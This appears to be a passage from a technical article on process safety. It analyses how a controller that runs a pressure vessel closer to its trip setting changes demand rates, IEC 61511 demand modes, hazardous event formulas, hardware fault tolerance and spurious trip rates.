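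The defense would work completely if the controller reduced upsets by the same proportion as ordinary variation. With a mean upset of 0.8 bar and a margin of 4 bar, upsets would cause 0.07 demands a year, as before. Such a reduction is possible for disturbances that develop slowly or that the controller can predict. It is much less likely when the controller has already opened the outlet valve fully and the pressure is still rising. Anyone relying on the defense therefore needs evidence about upsets, which a few weeks of operation without them can't provide.

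Muske and Finegan improved the controls on a small column that concentrates ethanol, where the product had to stay above 74% purity by weight. The standard deviation of the purity fell from 2.495 to 0.263 percentage points, and the average fell from 79.82% to 74.54%, close to the 74.62% that the formula predicted. The share of samples below the limit was 4.2% before and 4.3% after. But they sampled every two minutes for only 240 minutes before and 90 minutes after, so those percentages represent only about five and two samples. The feed's flow and composition were constant throughout. Being below the limit 4% of the time was also tolerable because the limit was a quality specification, not a trip.

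Engineers also need to measure the reduction in variation on each plant before anyone moves the target, because economic MPC was steadier than tracking MPC in only some of the simulations by Liu and colleagues. Even a real reduction may raise $n_0$, which depends on how fast the pressure moves relative to how widely it varies. If a controller removes slow drifts but leaves the fast movements alone, $s$ falls while $v$ stays the same. Cutting $s$ from 1 bar to 0.8 bar then raises $n_0$ by a quarter, and the ordinary crossings with it. A designer who cared mainly about crossings could minimize them directly, which a profit objective normally doesn't do. *Existence of Minimum Upcrossing Controllers* (Hansson and Hagander, 1997) does this for a classical type of controller, searching over one parameter in a family of standard designs to minimize the probability that a signal rises through a level.

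### Where the model breaks

A normal distribution is convenient to assume but often wrong in the tails. On the ethanol column, the average before the improvement was 2.33 standard deviations above the limit. A normal distribution would put 1% of samples below the limit, but the actual figure was 4.2%. The data had two peaks, probably because operators were adjusting the column by hand. An error of about a factor of four is tolerable at 2.33 standard deviations, where there are some data to check the estimate against, but at five standard deviations there are usually no such data.

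Upsets can have heavier tails too, with very large ones more common than the exponential distribution allows. One alternative with the same mean of 1 bar gives

$$10 \left(1 + \frac{m}{2}\right)^{-3}$$

demands a year. At a 6-bar margin this is 0.16, six times the figure in the table, and at 4 bar it is 0.37, twice the figure. Heavy tails therefore make the original design look worse, but they make the move less important, since demands from upsets grow by a factor of 2.4 between 6 and 4 bar instead of 7.4. Five years of records would hardly settle which distribution is right. They would contain about 50 upsets, of which one distribution predicts that 0.9 will exceed 4 bar and the other predicts 1.9.

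Pressure also varies more at some times of year than at others, and an annual standard deviation can obscure this. Suppose the vessel has a standard deviation of 1.5 bar for one month, while a catalyst ages or the feed changes, and 0.94 bar for the other eleven. The annual figure is still 1 bar. But at a 5-bar margin, the vessel would have about 17 ordinary crossings a year, nearly all of them in that one month, instead of the 0.2 it would have with a constant standard deviation of 1 bar.

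Crossings can cluster even when the statistics don't change. Rice's formula gives only the average number of crossings, and Rawat and colleagues derive how much the count varies around it. In a slow system that doesn't oscillate, the signal can cross the level several times during one long excursion, so crossings come in bursts. An oscillating system tends to space them out. Both effects fade as the level moves more standard deviations from the mean, until crossings occur independently. Clustering should therefore affect the alarm at two standard deviations more than the trip at five. On a real vessel, the first crossing of the trip setting shuts off the feed, so a burst counts as one demand and the formula overstates the number of demands.

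The mathematics also requires a smooth signal. Masoliver and Palassini note that some common models of random motion are too jagged to have a rate of change, so $n_0$ doesn't exist for them. A similar problem arises in practice with noisy measurements, where sampling more often finds more crossings because the count includes electrical noise. Sudden jumps, such as those from a valve slamming shut, need an extended formula. *Rice Formula for processes with jumps and applications* (2012) reviews formulas of this kind.

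The model fails for a different reason when the controller reacts as a variable nears its limit. The conventional controller on the Tennessee Eastman process, for example, cut production when a variable came close. Such control compresses the upper side of the distribution, so a pressure may reach 29 bar quite often but 30 almost never, and Rice's formula then predicts too many demands. A learned policy might respond in the same way or the opposite way, depending on how its training treated trips. In both cases, data from 24 bar are of little use for predicting behavior at 26, because the policy is not yet reacting to the limit at 24.

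The size of the upsets may also change with the operating point. If the controller raises the feed by a quarter as well as the pressure, a sudden restriction downstream will probably cause a larger pressure rise. If the mean upset grows to 1.25 bar, the demands caused by upsets at a 4-bar margin rise from 0.18 to 0.41 a year.

Retraining changes all these quantities at once, and averaging the margin over versions of a policy gives a misleading demand rate. Suppose a company retrains its controller every quarter, and three versions hold a 5-bar margin while the fourth holds 4. The average margin is 4.75 bar, for which the model predicts 0.75 demands a year. The true average rate over the four quarters is 4.7 a year, because the fourth version causes almost all the demands. The company could not have predicted this increase from the number of demands in the first three quarters.

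## When a rarely used trip becomes a frequently used one

The example vessel places a demand on its SIF about once in 39 years at 24 bar and about every five months at 25.5 bar. This increase moves the SIF from low demand mode to high demand mode under IEC 61511, and multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg no longer gives the right risk.

### The three modes

IEC 61511 classifies safety instrumented functions (SIFs) by how often they have to act. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) defines three modes. A low-demand SIF acts only when the process needs it, and no more than once a year. A high-demand SIF also acts only when needed, but more than once a year. A continuous-mode SIF keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so there are no separate demands.

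Lundteigen (2024), in *Cought in the middle*, explains the difference between demand modes using the example of a stuck safety valve. In low-demand mode, a proof test will probably reveal the fault before the process needs the valve. In high-demand mode, a test will reveal it in time only if tests are frequent enough. In continuous mode, the fault has immediate consequences, and nobody has time to repair it.

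The SIL of a low-demand SIF depends on PFDavg, while the SIL of a continuous-mode SIF depends on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Designers may choose either measure for a high-demand SIF.

| Level | PFDavg | PFH | PFH as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
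| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The example SIF has a PFDavg of 0.02 and 0.04 dangerous failures a year (4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour). Both figures fall in SIL 1, so its SIL would stay the same if the mode changed.

Process engineers mostly work with low-demand SIFs. *High/low demand* (Lundteigen and Kvam, 2025) gives railway signals, emergency-stop circuits and door switches on machines as traditional examples of functions that act often or all the time. But high-demand SIFs also occur on process plants. In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, King collected counts from specialists in oil and gas, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and 8 of their 273 SIFs were high-demand. He puts the share at up to 10%, although that upper figure comes from one batch pharmaceutical plant where one of ten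 SIFs was high-demand.

Opinions differ on whether a plant should tolerate such rates. exida, a consultancy that certifies safety equipment, writes in its post *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year* that companies would redesign a process rather than accept ten demands a year, but King describes a flare system with 22 a year.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

King considers a SIF identical to the one on the example vessel. At one demand in ten years, the usual calculation, which multiplies demand rate by PFDavg, gives 0.002 hazardous events a year. At 100 demands a year, it gives 2 events a year for the same SIF, which fails only once in 25 years. King objects that hazardous events can't be more frequent than failures of the SIF.

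The product is so high because it counts every demand that arrives while the SIF is broken. A fault lasts half a year on average, long enough for about 50 demands, and 50 events in 25 years is 2 a year. For that, the plant would have to keep running through 50 missed trips without anyone repairing the SIF. King's objection is correct if the first missed trip causes the accident or alerts someone to the fault.

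A better calculation counts only the first missed trip after each failure. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, $\tau$ the time between proof tests and $D$ the demand rate. Suppose a fault arises when there is a time $x$ left until the next test. If demands arrive at random, the probability that at least one arrives before the test is

$$1 - e^{-Dx}$$

As long as $\lambda\tau$ is small, the fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so $x$ is equally likely to have any value from 0 to $\tau$. The average probability that a demand arrives before the test is then

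$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \left(1 - e^{-Dx}\right) dx = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}$$

Multiplying by the failure rate gives the hazardous event frequency:

$$H = \lambda\left[1 - \frac{1 - e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}\right]$$

When $D\tau$ is small, the bracket is close to $D\tau/2$, so $H$ is approximately the familiar product of $D$ and $\lambda\tau/2$. As $D\tau$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and $H$ approaches $\lambda$, because a demand nearly always arrives before the next test and nearly every dangerous failure therefore leads to a hazardous event.

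King uses a simpler formula from a book by the chemical safety engineer Trevor Kletz:

$$H \approx \lambda\left(1 - e^{-D\tau/2}\right)$$

This approximation treats every fault as if it had exactly half an interval left to run. That makes the result too high, by at most about 15%, because the probability of a demand rises more and more slowly as the time gets longer.

For the demand rates from the previous section, the three methods give these frequencies, where a hazardous event means that the pressure passes 30 bar with the feed still open:

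| Average pressure | Demands a year | Simple product | Kletz's formula | Full formula | One event in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | 0.026 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1,900 years |
| 25 bar | 0.26 | 0.0052 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | 210 years |
| 25.5 bar | 2.2 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 42 years |
| 26 bar | 17.8 | 0.36 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 26 years |

Losing the first bar of margin increases hazardous events by the largest factor. Between 24 and 25 bar, demands increase tenfold and hazardous events almost as much. Between 25.5 and 26 bar, demands increase eightfold but events increase by only 60%, because the event frequency is already close to the SIF's own failure rate of 0.04 a year. Over the whole range, demands grow by a factor of about 700 and events by a factor of about 70.

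Despite the leveling off, the risk of rupture is much higher at 26 bar than at 24. At 24 bar, demands were so rare that tests found all but about one in 77 of the SIF's faults before the SIF was needed. At 26 bar, demands are too frequent for tests to provide that protection. If the relief valve fails on one demand in 100, the vessel would rupture once in about 2,600 years instead of once in 190,000.

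Lundteigen tested the two limiting cases with a Markov model, which describes a system as moving between a few states at fixed rates. Her four states combined a working or failed SIF with the presence or absence of a demand. The SIF failed once in a million hours, the test interval was a year and each demand lasted a day. The result followed the simple product at low demand rates and approached the failure rate at high ones. If the length of each demand is ignored, her model reduces to

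$$H \approx \lambda \, \frac{D\tau}{2 + D\tau}$$

For the example vessel at 25.5 bar, this gives 0.021 events a year, against 0.024 from the full formula and 0.027 from Kletz's. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the demand rate, so any of the three formulas would do, but the simple product gives 0.044, which is too high.

### Why once a year is only a convention

The formula's result depends on $D\tau$, the average number of demands per test interval, and doesn't change suddenly at one demand a year. King therefore also treats a SIF as high-demand if $D\tau$ is well above 1, even if demands come less than once a year.

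Suppose the example SIF is tested only every four years and receives 0.9 demands a year, which officially makes it a low-demand SIF. Its PFDavg is 0.08, and multiplying this by the demand rate gives 0.072 events a year, nearly twice the rate at which the SIF fails. The full formula gives about 0.029.

Older definitions took the test interval into account. Lundteigen notes that IEC 61508 once had a second criterion, under which a SIF counted as high-demand if it received more than two demands per test interval. At two demands per interval, the simple product equals the failure rate. exida's *Mode (Low Demand)* is stricter and requires less than one demand per two test intervals. At that limit, the product is 17% too high. HSE's rule of thumb sets the test interval at a tenth of the time between demands, which reduces the error to 3%.

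A company that recorded the mode once, at the design stage, may therefore be using the wrong formula and hardware rules after installing a learned controller.

### One flare drum, two safety integrity levels

The choice between PFDavg and PFH can change the SIL that a SIF needs. Lundteigen and colleagues illustrate this with a flare drum, a vessel that receives gas from equipment relieving its pressure. The drum's outlet stays closed until the pressure reaches a setpoint, and then a SIF opens an emergency valve. If the SIF fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The company tolerates one hazardous event in 10,000 years, and demands come two to five times a year.

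Lundteigen and Kvam work through the same case and assume that the mechanical device fails one time in 100. With two demands a year, the PFDavg method requires

$$\text{PFDavg} \le \frac{0.0001}{2 \times 0.01} = 0.005$$

which is SIL 2. The PFH method leaves out the demand rate:

$$\text{PFH} \le \frac{0.0001}{0.01} = 0.01 \text{ per year} = 1.14 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

This is SIL 1. As demands increase, the gap widens:

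| Demands a year | PFDavg required | SIL by PFDavg | SIL by PFH | Tests a year needed to meet the PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | Limit of 2 and 3 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 3 | 1 | 36 |

The last column is for hardware with a total failure rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the company tolerated only one event in 100,000 years, this hardware would need ten times as many tests, or about one a day at 20 demands a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such schedules unrealistic and expect the extra wear to make the equipment less reliable.

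For this hardware, the PFH method is no more lenient than the PFDavg method. A failure rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is within SIL 1, but it is 3.6 times the limit that the PFH method sets. With two demands and one test a year, the full formula gives 0.020 missed trips a year, twice the 0.01 the company can accept. An engineer who bought a typical SIL 1 function because of the PFH calculation would therefore miss the target. The same hardware would meet it with the 3.6 tests a year that the PFDavg method requires.

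Even with the full formula, the test schedule is impractical at high demand rates. At 20 demands a year, the formula requires 29 tests instead of 36. Testing can find a fault before the next demand only if tests are more frequent than demands. Beyond a few demands a year, the plant therefore needs a more reliable SIF or fewer demands.

King's example also concerns a flare drum, whose gas normally returns to a compressor. If the compressor trips or receives more gas than it can handle, the pressure rises and a SIF opens a valve. The project team expected another low-demand SIF until people who had operated similar plants estimated 22 demands a year.

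Two mechanical devices come after the SIF, and each fails one time in 100. Escaping gas ignites one time in five, and the target is one explosion in a million years. King calculates the failure rate that the SIF may have:

$$\lambda \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 10^{-6} \text{ per year}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05 \text{ per year}$$

This is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or SIL 1. With the simple product, the SIF would need a PFDavg of 0.0023, which is SIL 2. King argues that a SIL 2 function would be unnecessary and would cost more to design, install and maintain. He is right for this drum, because a SIF that fails 0.05 times a year can't cause more than 0.05 events a year, however many demands it receives.

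### Which measure to use

According to Lundteigen and Kvam, IEC 61511 describes the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) as usually the better measure for high-demand safety instrumented functions, but doesn't say when the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is suitable. There are good arguments for both measures.

PFH is correct in the limit of many demands, and it has an advantage with a learned controller because it doesn't depend on a demand rate that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose the owners of the example vessel will accept the pressure passing 30 bar with the feed open no more than once in 500 years. If the SIF fails dangerously no more than once in 500 years, no controller can break that target by causing more demands. But this SIF would cost more, because it would have to be 20 times as reliable as the existing one.

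PFH is also needlessly pessimistic when demands are fairly rare. At one demand a year with yearly tests, the full formula gives the example vessel 0.015 events a year, or one every 68 years. Using the failure rate alone gives one every 25 years.

Engineers can use PFDavg to work out how often the plant has to test the SIF. For a single-channel function, PFH equals the failure rate whatever the test interval, so an engineer looking only at PFH would see no reason to test at all. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that engineers have misread the PFH formulas to mean that the time between full renewals doesn't matter.

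Lundteigen suggests allowing the use of PFDavg for up to an average of two or three demands a year if the plant tests the SIF at least as often as demands arrive. The simple product is then at most 36% too high, which is a modest error on the cautious side. For the PFH method, Lundteigen and Kvam propose a test interval of two divided by the demand rate. The example vessel would then need a test every 11 months at 25.5 bar but every six weeks at 26 bar, and few plants would accept testing that often.

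The choice also affects the rest of the risk calculation. *Layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. *High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA* (2016) points out that this method assumes a PFDavg for every safeguard, although a single scenario may mix safeguards in different modes. King solves this by starting the calculation with the failure of the SIF and multiplying only by the safeguards that come after it.

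The calculation then excludes everything before the SIF, including the alarm, the operator's response and the quality of the control. King's method gives a company no credit for installing a smoother controller, but it also doesn't depend on unverified claims about the controller.

Where the demand rate is reasonably well known, a company could use the full formula. An easier rule is to take the smaller of the simple product and the failure rate. Under the formula's assumptions, the result is never too low and at most 76% too high, with the largest error at two demands per test interval.

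### When one valve is no longer enough

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a part of the SIF can have while still working. A single shutdown valve has a fault tolerance of 0. Two valves in series have a fault tolerance of 1, because either can stop the flow.

IEC 61511 sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance for each SIL. Lundteigen and colleagues list it as 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4, in every mode. Only the SIL 2 minimum depends on the mode. It is 0 for low-demand SIFs and 1 for high-demand and continuous ones.

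A SIL 2 SIF with a single valve could therefore meet this requirement at one demand every four years but fail it at two demands a year. If a change to the control software caused that increase, the plant might have to shut down to install a second valve and a second transmitter. The standard also allows alternative routes through IEC 61508, which have their own conditions on failure data and diagnostics.

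The rule applies whether the designers use PFDavg or PFH. But the two methods can lead to different SILs, so the choice can still determine how much hardware a plant needs. For the flare drum with two demands a year, the PFH method gives SIL 1, which permits a single valve, while the PFDavg method gives SIL 2, which requires two. Lundteigen and Kvam therefore advise designers to choose the method before they derive the SIL.

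Faults that the diagnostics catch hardly matter in low-demand mode but need more attention at high demand rates. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that, in high-demand mode, any dangerous failure may lead to a hazardous event unless the SIS automatically takes the process to a safe state in time. At 18 demands a year, the chance of a demand during an eight-hour repair is still only about 1.6%, but that risk recurs with every repair.

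### Demands as tests

Each successful response to a demand is evidence that the SIF works, which is why the hazardous event frequency levels off. The example SIF fails on about one demand in 50 at 24 bar, but on only about one in 470 at 26 bar, because at 26 bar the last demand was probably less than a month ago and a fault has had little time to develop since then.

A demand can test a trip better than a scheduled proof test because it exercises the whole chain from transmitter to valve under real conditions, which proof tests seldom do. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend a strategy that credits successful responses to demands alongside regular proof tests, and suggest building on a method in a 2014 Norwegian reliability handbook.

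The credit depends on someone noticing when the SIF fails to respond. At 26 bar, about 17.6 of the vessel's 17.8 yearly demands come from ordinary variation. These last about a minute each, and the pressure would normally fall back by itself even if the feed stayed open. If the shutdown valve had seized, the plant would keep running normally.

The other 0.18 demands a year come from upsets. Suppose once an upset reaches 30 bar, the pressure keeps rising unless the SIF closes the feed. If staff notice every missed trip and repair the SIF at once, it is out of action about 0.2% of the time, and an upset reaches 30 bar while it is broken 0.0004 times a year. If missed trips go unnoticed until the yearly test, the SIF is out of action 2% of the time, and such upsets occur 0.0036 times a year, nine times as often.

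The lower figure is slightly better than the 0.0005 at 24 bar. In principle, then, harmless crossings that test the SIF 18 times a year could offset the greater number of dangerous upsets. But the plant would have to shut down and restart 18 times a year, and the result holds only if every crossing is a complete test. For that, staff would at least have to compare the control system's pressure records with the SIS's record of trips.

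Redundant equipment makes a successful demand less informative. If a feed line has two shutdown valves and one of them closes, the flow stops and the trip looks successful, even if the other valve has been stuck for months. The plant has to record the position of each valve to count the demand as a test of both. It also has to check whether each valve closed fully and in time, since one that takes 25 seconds instead of 8 may be too slow for a faster upset.

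Replacing proof tests with demands has another danger. Suppose the owners of the example vessel stretch the test interval from one year to five because the SIF trips 18 times a year anyway. If a retrained controller later moves the pressure back to 24 bar, the demands nearly stop, and the SIF is tested only once every five years. The vessel then has 0.0025 hazardous events a year, almost five times as many as it had at 24 bar with yearly tests.

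### Wear and failure data

The formula assumes that the SIF's failure rate stays the same however often it acts. Each trip moves the valve through its full stroke, possibly against high flow, and may wear its seals and seat. If every operation carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a dangerous fault, the failure rate becomes

$$\lambda = 0.04 + 0.001 D$$

At 24 bar this makes no practical difference. At 26 bar it raises the failure rate from 0.040 to 0.058 a year and the rate of hazardous events from 0.038 to 0.055 a year. The curve no longer levels off, because more demands now also mean more failures.

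Frequent movement can also help, for example by keeping a valve from sticking. The exida post on assumed demands compares two certificates for the same solenoid valve. One assumes ten demands a year and gives a dangerous failure rate of 4.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or about one failure in 250,000 years. The other, exida's own, gives a rate more than 400 times as high, 1.88 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 600 years. The certificates may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that regular use makes the valve 400 times as reliable. But an engineer would have little basis for using the lower figure for a valve that moves once a year.

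A company whose controller changes the demand rate should therefore check what level of use its failure data are based on. The figures it chose for a valve that rarely moved may be too high or too low for one that moves every three weeks.

### When the assumed demand rate is too low

Designers normally have no record of demands when they size a SIF for a new plant. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* argues that a plant can then exceed its tolerable risk by nearly a factor of ten, even though the SIF meets its nominal requirements. The example vessel's designers assumed one demand every ten years and expected 0.002 hazardous events a year. If demands come once a year, the full formula gives 0.0147 hazardous events a year, more than seven times what they expected.

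Ten is not the upper limit, however. If demands become very frequent, hazardous events approach the SIF's failure rate of 0.04 a year, which is 20 times the original estimate. In general, the largest possible excess is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{D_0 \times \lambda\tau/2} = \frac{2}{D_0\tau}$$

where $D_0$ is the demand rate that the designers assumed. The failure rate cancels, so buying better hardware doesn't reduce the ratio unless the company also sets a stricter target. With yearly tests, an assumption of one demand in 100 years could be wrong by a factor of 200.

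exida recommends that designers never assume fewer than about one demand in ten years, because they need a rate that operating data can verify. On a plant with yearly tests, this floor limits the excess to a factor of 20. It would cost little where the true rate is near the floor, but where demands really come once in 100 years, the company would pay for a SIF ten times as reliable as it needs.

A low demand rate is hard to verify on one vessel. If demands arrive at random, a company needs 30 years without a demand to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten years. Thirty similar vessels could provide the same evidence in a year if they all run at similar margins to the trip setting. A learned controller that sets a different pressure on each vessel, or changes its policy every few months, would make those records much harder to combine.

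The floor also offers little protection against a controller that causes 2 or 18 demands a year. Reducing the demand rate may then be more sensible than strengthening the SIF. Lundteigen shows how this could work on a flare drum, where an ordinary control valve opens at a lower pressure than the safety valve. The SIF is low-demand when the control valve is in service and high-demand when it is not.

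### The next edition of the standard

The current rules will probably apply for some time. IEC (2016) intends to leave the second edition of IEC 61511 unchanged until 2028, its listed stability date. WIB (2025), an association of companies that use process instruments, also lists the next edition for 2028. Lundteigen and colleagues want guidance on counting demands as tests, either in part 2 of IEC 61511 or in a separate technical report.

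The revision of the parent standard, IEC 61508, is further along. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and publication should follow in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft (IEC, 2025) keeps low, high and continuous demand as separate modes. The changes IEC lists for part 6, which contains the reliability formulas, include corrections and explanations of when each formula applies.

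## Spurious trips near the setting

When the example vessel runs at 25 bar, its true pressure reaches 30 bar about once in four years. The plant will shut down more often than that because the SIF sometimes acts at lower pressures. Operators see the feed close either way, and logging every case as a "high-pressure trip" groups together events with quite different causes.

### Demands, component trips and measurement trips

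| Event | True pressure | Example | As the vessel runs closer to 30 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 30 bar | An upset raises the pressure | More frequent |
| Component trip | Any | The solenoid valve's coil burns out | No change |
| Measurement trip | Somewhat below 30 bar | The transmitter reads 0.5 bar high | More frequent |

A solenoid coil is as likely to burn out at 24 bar as at 26, but a measurement error can cause a trip only if the pressure is close enough to 30 bar.

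Measurement trips are easy to mistake for demands. If the transmitter reads 0.5 bar high, the SIF acts at a true pressure of 29.5 bar, but the SIS records 30 bar, and the alarm at 28 bar has already sounded. Someone has to check the transmitter's calibration or compare its record with another transmitter's to find out that the pressure never reached the trip setting.

*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, classifies these events by how far the effect spreads. In a spurious operation, a single component acts without a demand. In a spurious trip, the whole SIF does so, and a spurious shutdown stops part or all of the process. If a SIF needs two transmitters to agree, one transmitter that fails high causes a spurious operation but no trip.

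### What the usual formulas count

IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each SIF. According to Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, safety engineers often ignore this requirement, and the standard gives no formula for the calculation. Ye builds one from component failures. For a single channel, the spurious trip rate is

$$\text{STR} = \lambda_S \quad \text{or} \quad \text{STR} = \lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}$$

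where $\lambda_S$ is the rate of safe failures and $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics catch. The second version applies if the designers have made the SIF trip whenever the diagnostics find such a fault.

The SIF's component trip rate is the sum of the rates for its sensor, logic solver and valve. Suppose the example vessel's transmitter causes 0.02 component trips a year and the rest of the SIF causes 0.03. The total is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If the company allows one spurious trip every ten years, the SIF passes. It would pass at any operating pressure, because the formula doesn't include pressure.

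Lundteigen and Rausand add a term for false demands. These include events that the SIS wrongly treats as demands, such as sunlight triggering a flame detector, and real but unintended demands, such as the flame from a welding job. A transmitter that reads high could count as the first type. However, the analyst has to supply the rate of false demands as a fixed number, and the formula does not connect it to the margin, so a rate estimated from records at 24 bar would be far too low at 25 bar.

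### A transmitter that reads half a bar high

The designers of the example vessel allowed for a difference of up to 1 bar between its two transmitters, so an error of 0.5 bar is well within what they expected. If the safety transmitter reads 0.5 bar high, the SIF acts at 29.5 bar, and a 5-bar margin shrinks to 4.5. The earlier model of ordinary variation and upsets then gives these rates:

| Average pressure | Trips a year, accurate transmitter | Trips a year, reading 0.5 bar high | Measurement trips a year |
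|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| 25 bar | 0.26 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 26 bar | 17.8 | 115 | 97 |

At 24 bar, the error adds one trip about every 34 years, fewer than the component failures cause. At 25 bar, the same error raises trips from about one every four years to about two a year, and nearly nine in ten of them are spurious. No plant would tolerate the trip rate at 26 bar, but someone would probably find the fault within weeks.

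The number of trips is some evidence of which kind they are. Lundteigen and Rausand treat spurious trips as random events at a constant rate, and that assumption is roughly right for demands too. If the transmitter is accurate, the vessel at 25 bar averages 0.31 trips a year, including component trips, and has a 4% chance of two or more in a year. If the transmitter reads 0.5 bar high, the chance of two or more is 66%. Two trips in a year are a good reason to check the calibration before blaming the controller.

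An error in the other direction is harder to notice. If the transmitter reads 0.5 bar low, the SIF acts at 30.5 bar, and trips while the plant runs at 25 bar fall to one in 18 years. The plant seems to run better, but after a blocked outlet the SIF starts five seconds late, leaving it 25 seconds instead of 30 before the relief valve opens. A plant that recalibrates transmitters only after unwanted trips will correct only the ones that read high.

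If half of a company's vessels have transmitters that read 0.5 bar high and the other half 0.5 bar low, the errors do not cancel in the trip rate either. The average is 1.1 trips per vessel a year, more than four times the rate with accurate transmitters.

### Noise

Noise moves the reading up and down around the true pressure within seconds. It adds only a little to the total variation. With noise of 0.3 bar on top of a pressure that varies by 1 bar, the standard deviation of the reading is

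$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} = 1.04 \text{ bar}$$

Each time the pressure comes close to 30 bar, fast noise gives the reading many chances to cross it. If the noise swings through its average every ten seconds, the crossing formula gives about nine crossings a year at 25 bar instead of 0.2. Several of these usually occur during the same brief rise in pressure and count as one trip, so the plant would have roughly four trips a year.

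### What voting can and can't remove

Designers can fit several transmitters and combine their readings by voting. 1oo2 (one out of two) means that the SIF acts if either of two transmitters reads above the setting, and 2oo3 means that it acts if at least two of three do. A single transmitter is 1oo1.

The more easily an arrangement acts on a real demand, the more easily it also acts without one. A 1oo2 pair can lose one transmitter to a dangerous failure and still work, but a single safe failure trips the plant. A 2oo3 group tolerates one failure of either kind. If each transmitter causes spurious trips at a rate $\lambda$, Ye's formulas are

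$$\text{STR}_{1oo2} = 2\lambda, \qquad \text{STR}_{2oo3} = 6(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2 \, \text{MDT} + \beta\lambda$$

where MDT is the average time to repair a failed transmitter and $\beta$ is the share of failures that affect several transmitters at once. In the formula for 2oo3, the part with $\lambda^2$ covers a second transmitter failing by coincidence while the first is under repair. With $\lambda = 0.02$ a year, a one-day repair and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens about five times in a million years. Nearly all the remaining 0.002 trips a year come from common causes.

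Lundteigen and Rausand compare their method with a Norwegian one that predicts twice as many trips for 2oo3. They warn that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating $\beta$ may not suit spurious trips, because a cause that makes valves stick open doesn't necessarily make them close early.

None of these formulas covers drift. For the example vessel at 25 bar, the trip rates are:

| Voting | Component trips from transmitters | Other trips, one transmitter reads 0.5 bar high | Other trips, all read 0.5 bar high |
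|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1oo2 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2oo3 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 2.2 |

A 1oo2 pair acts on the higher of its two readings, so one bad transmitter can cause the extra trips. A 2oo3 group acts on the middle reading and ignores a single transmitter that reads high. If all three have drifted by the same amount, the middle reading has the same error and voting does not correct it. This can happen when the transmitters are the same model and age, or when a technician has calibrated them all against the same faulty gauge.

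Even independent drift weakens 2oo3 voting more than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that technicians repair a failed transmitter within hours or days, but drift can last until the next calibration. If each transmitter reads 0.5 bar high 10% of the time, at least two of the three do so 2.8% of the time. This is still much better than a 1oo2 pair, in which at least one transmitter reads high 19% of the time.

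Voting has a similar effect on independent noise. The middle of three readings varies about two-thirds as much as a single reading, so 0.3 bar of noise becomes 0.2 bar. The higher of two readings is on average 0.17 bar above the true pressure, which acts like a small upward drift.

### Restarting the plant

An unnecessary trip usually, but not always, leaves the plant in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, give the example of a valve that closes on the outlet of a production separator, which blocks the flow out while fluid may still be coming in. They also list stress on components and hazards while the plant is being restored. Restarting the plant is also dangerous after a trip caused by a genuine demand.

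Restarts are dangerous partly because, as the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2005) points out, operators run many automatic systems by hand during startup. Three of the 38 significant incidents the board had investigated since 1998 happened while a continuous process was starting up, and those three killed 22 people.

Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, by two ExxonMobil engineers, gives the most useful figure for comparing risk per hour. A typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in startups, shutdowns and abnormal or emergency operation, but more than half of its incidents happen then. An hour of such operation is therefore at least

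$$\frac{0.5/0.1}{0.5/0.9} = 9$$

times as dangerous as a normal hour. The engineers took their incident data from early work by I. M. Duguid, a consultant. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, later counted 1,000 incidents and found that 45% happened outside normal operation, which would make the ratio about seven.

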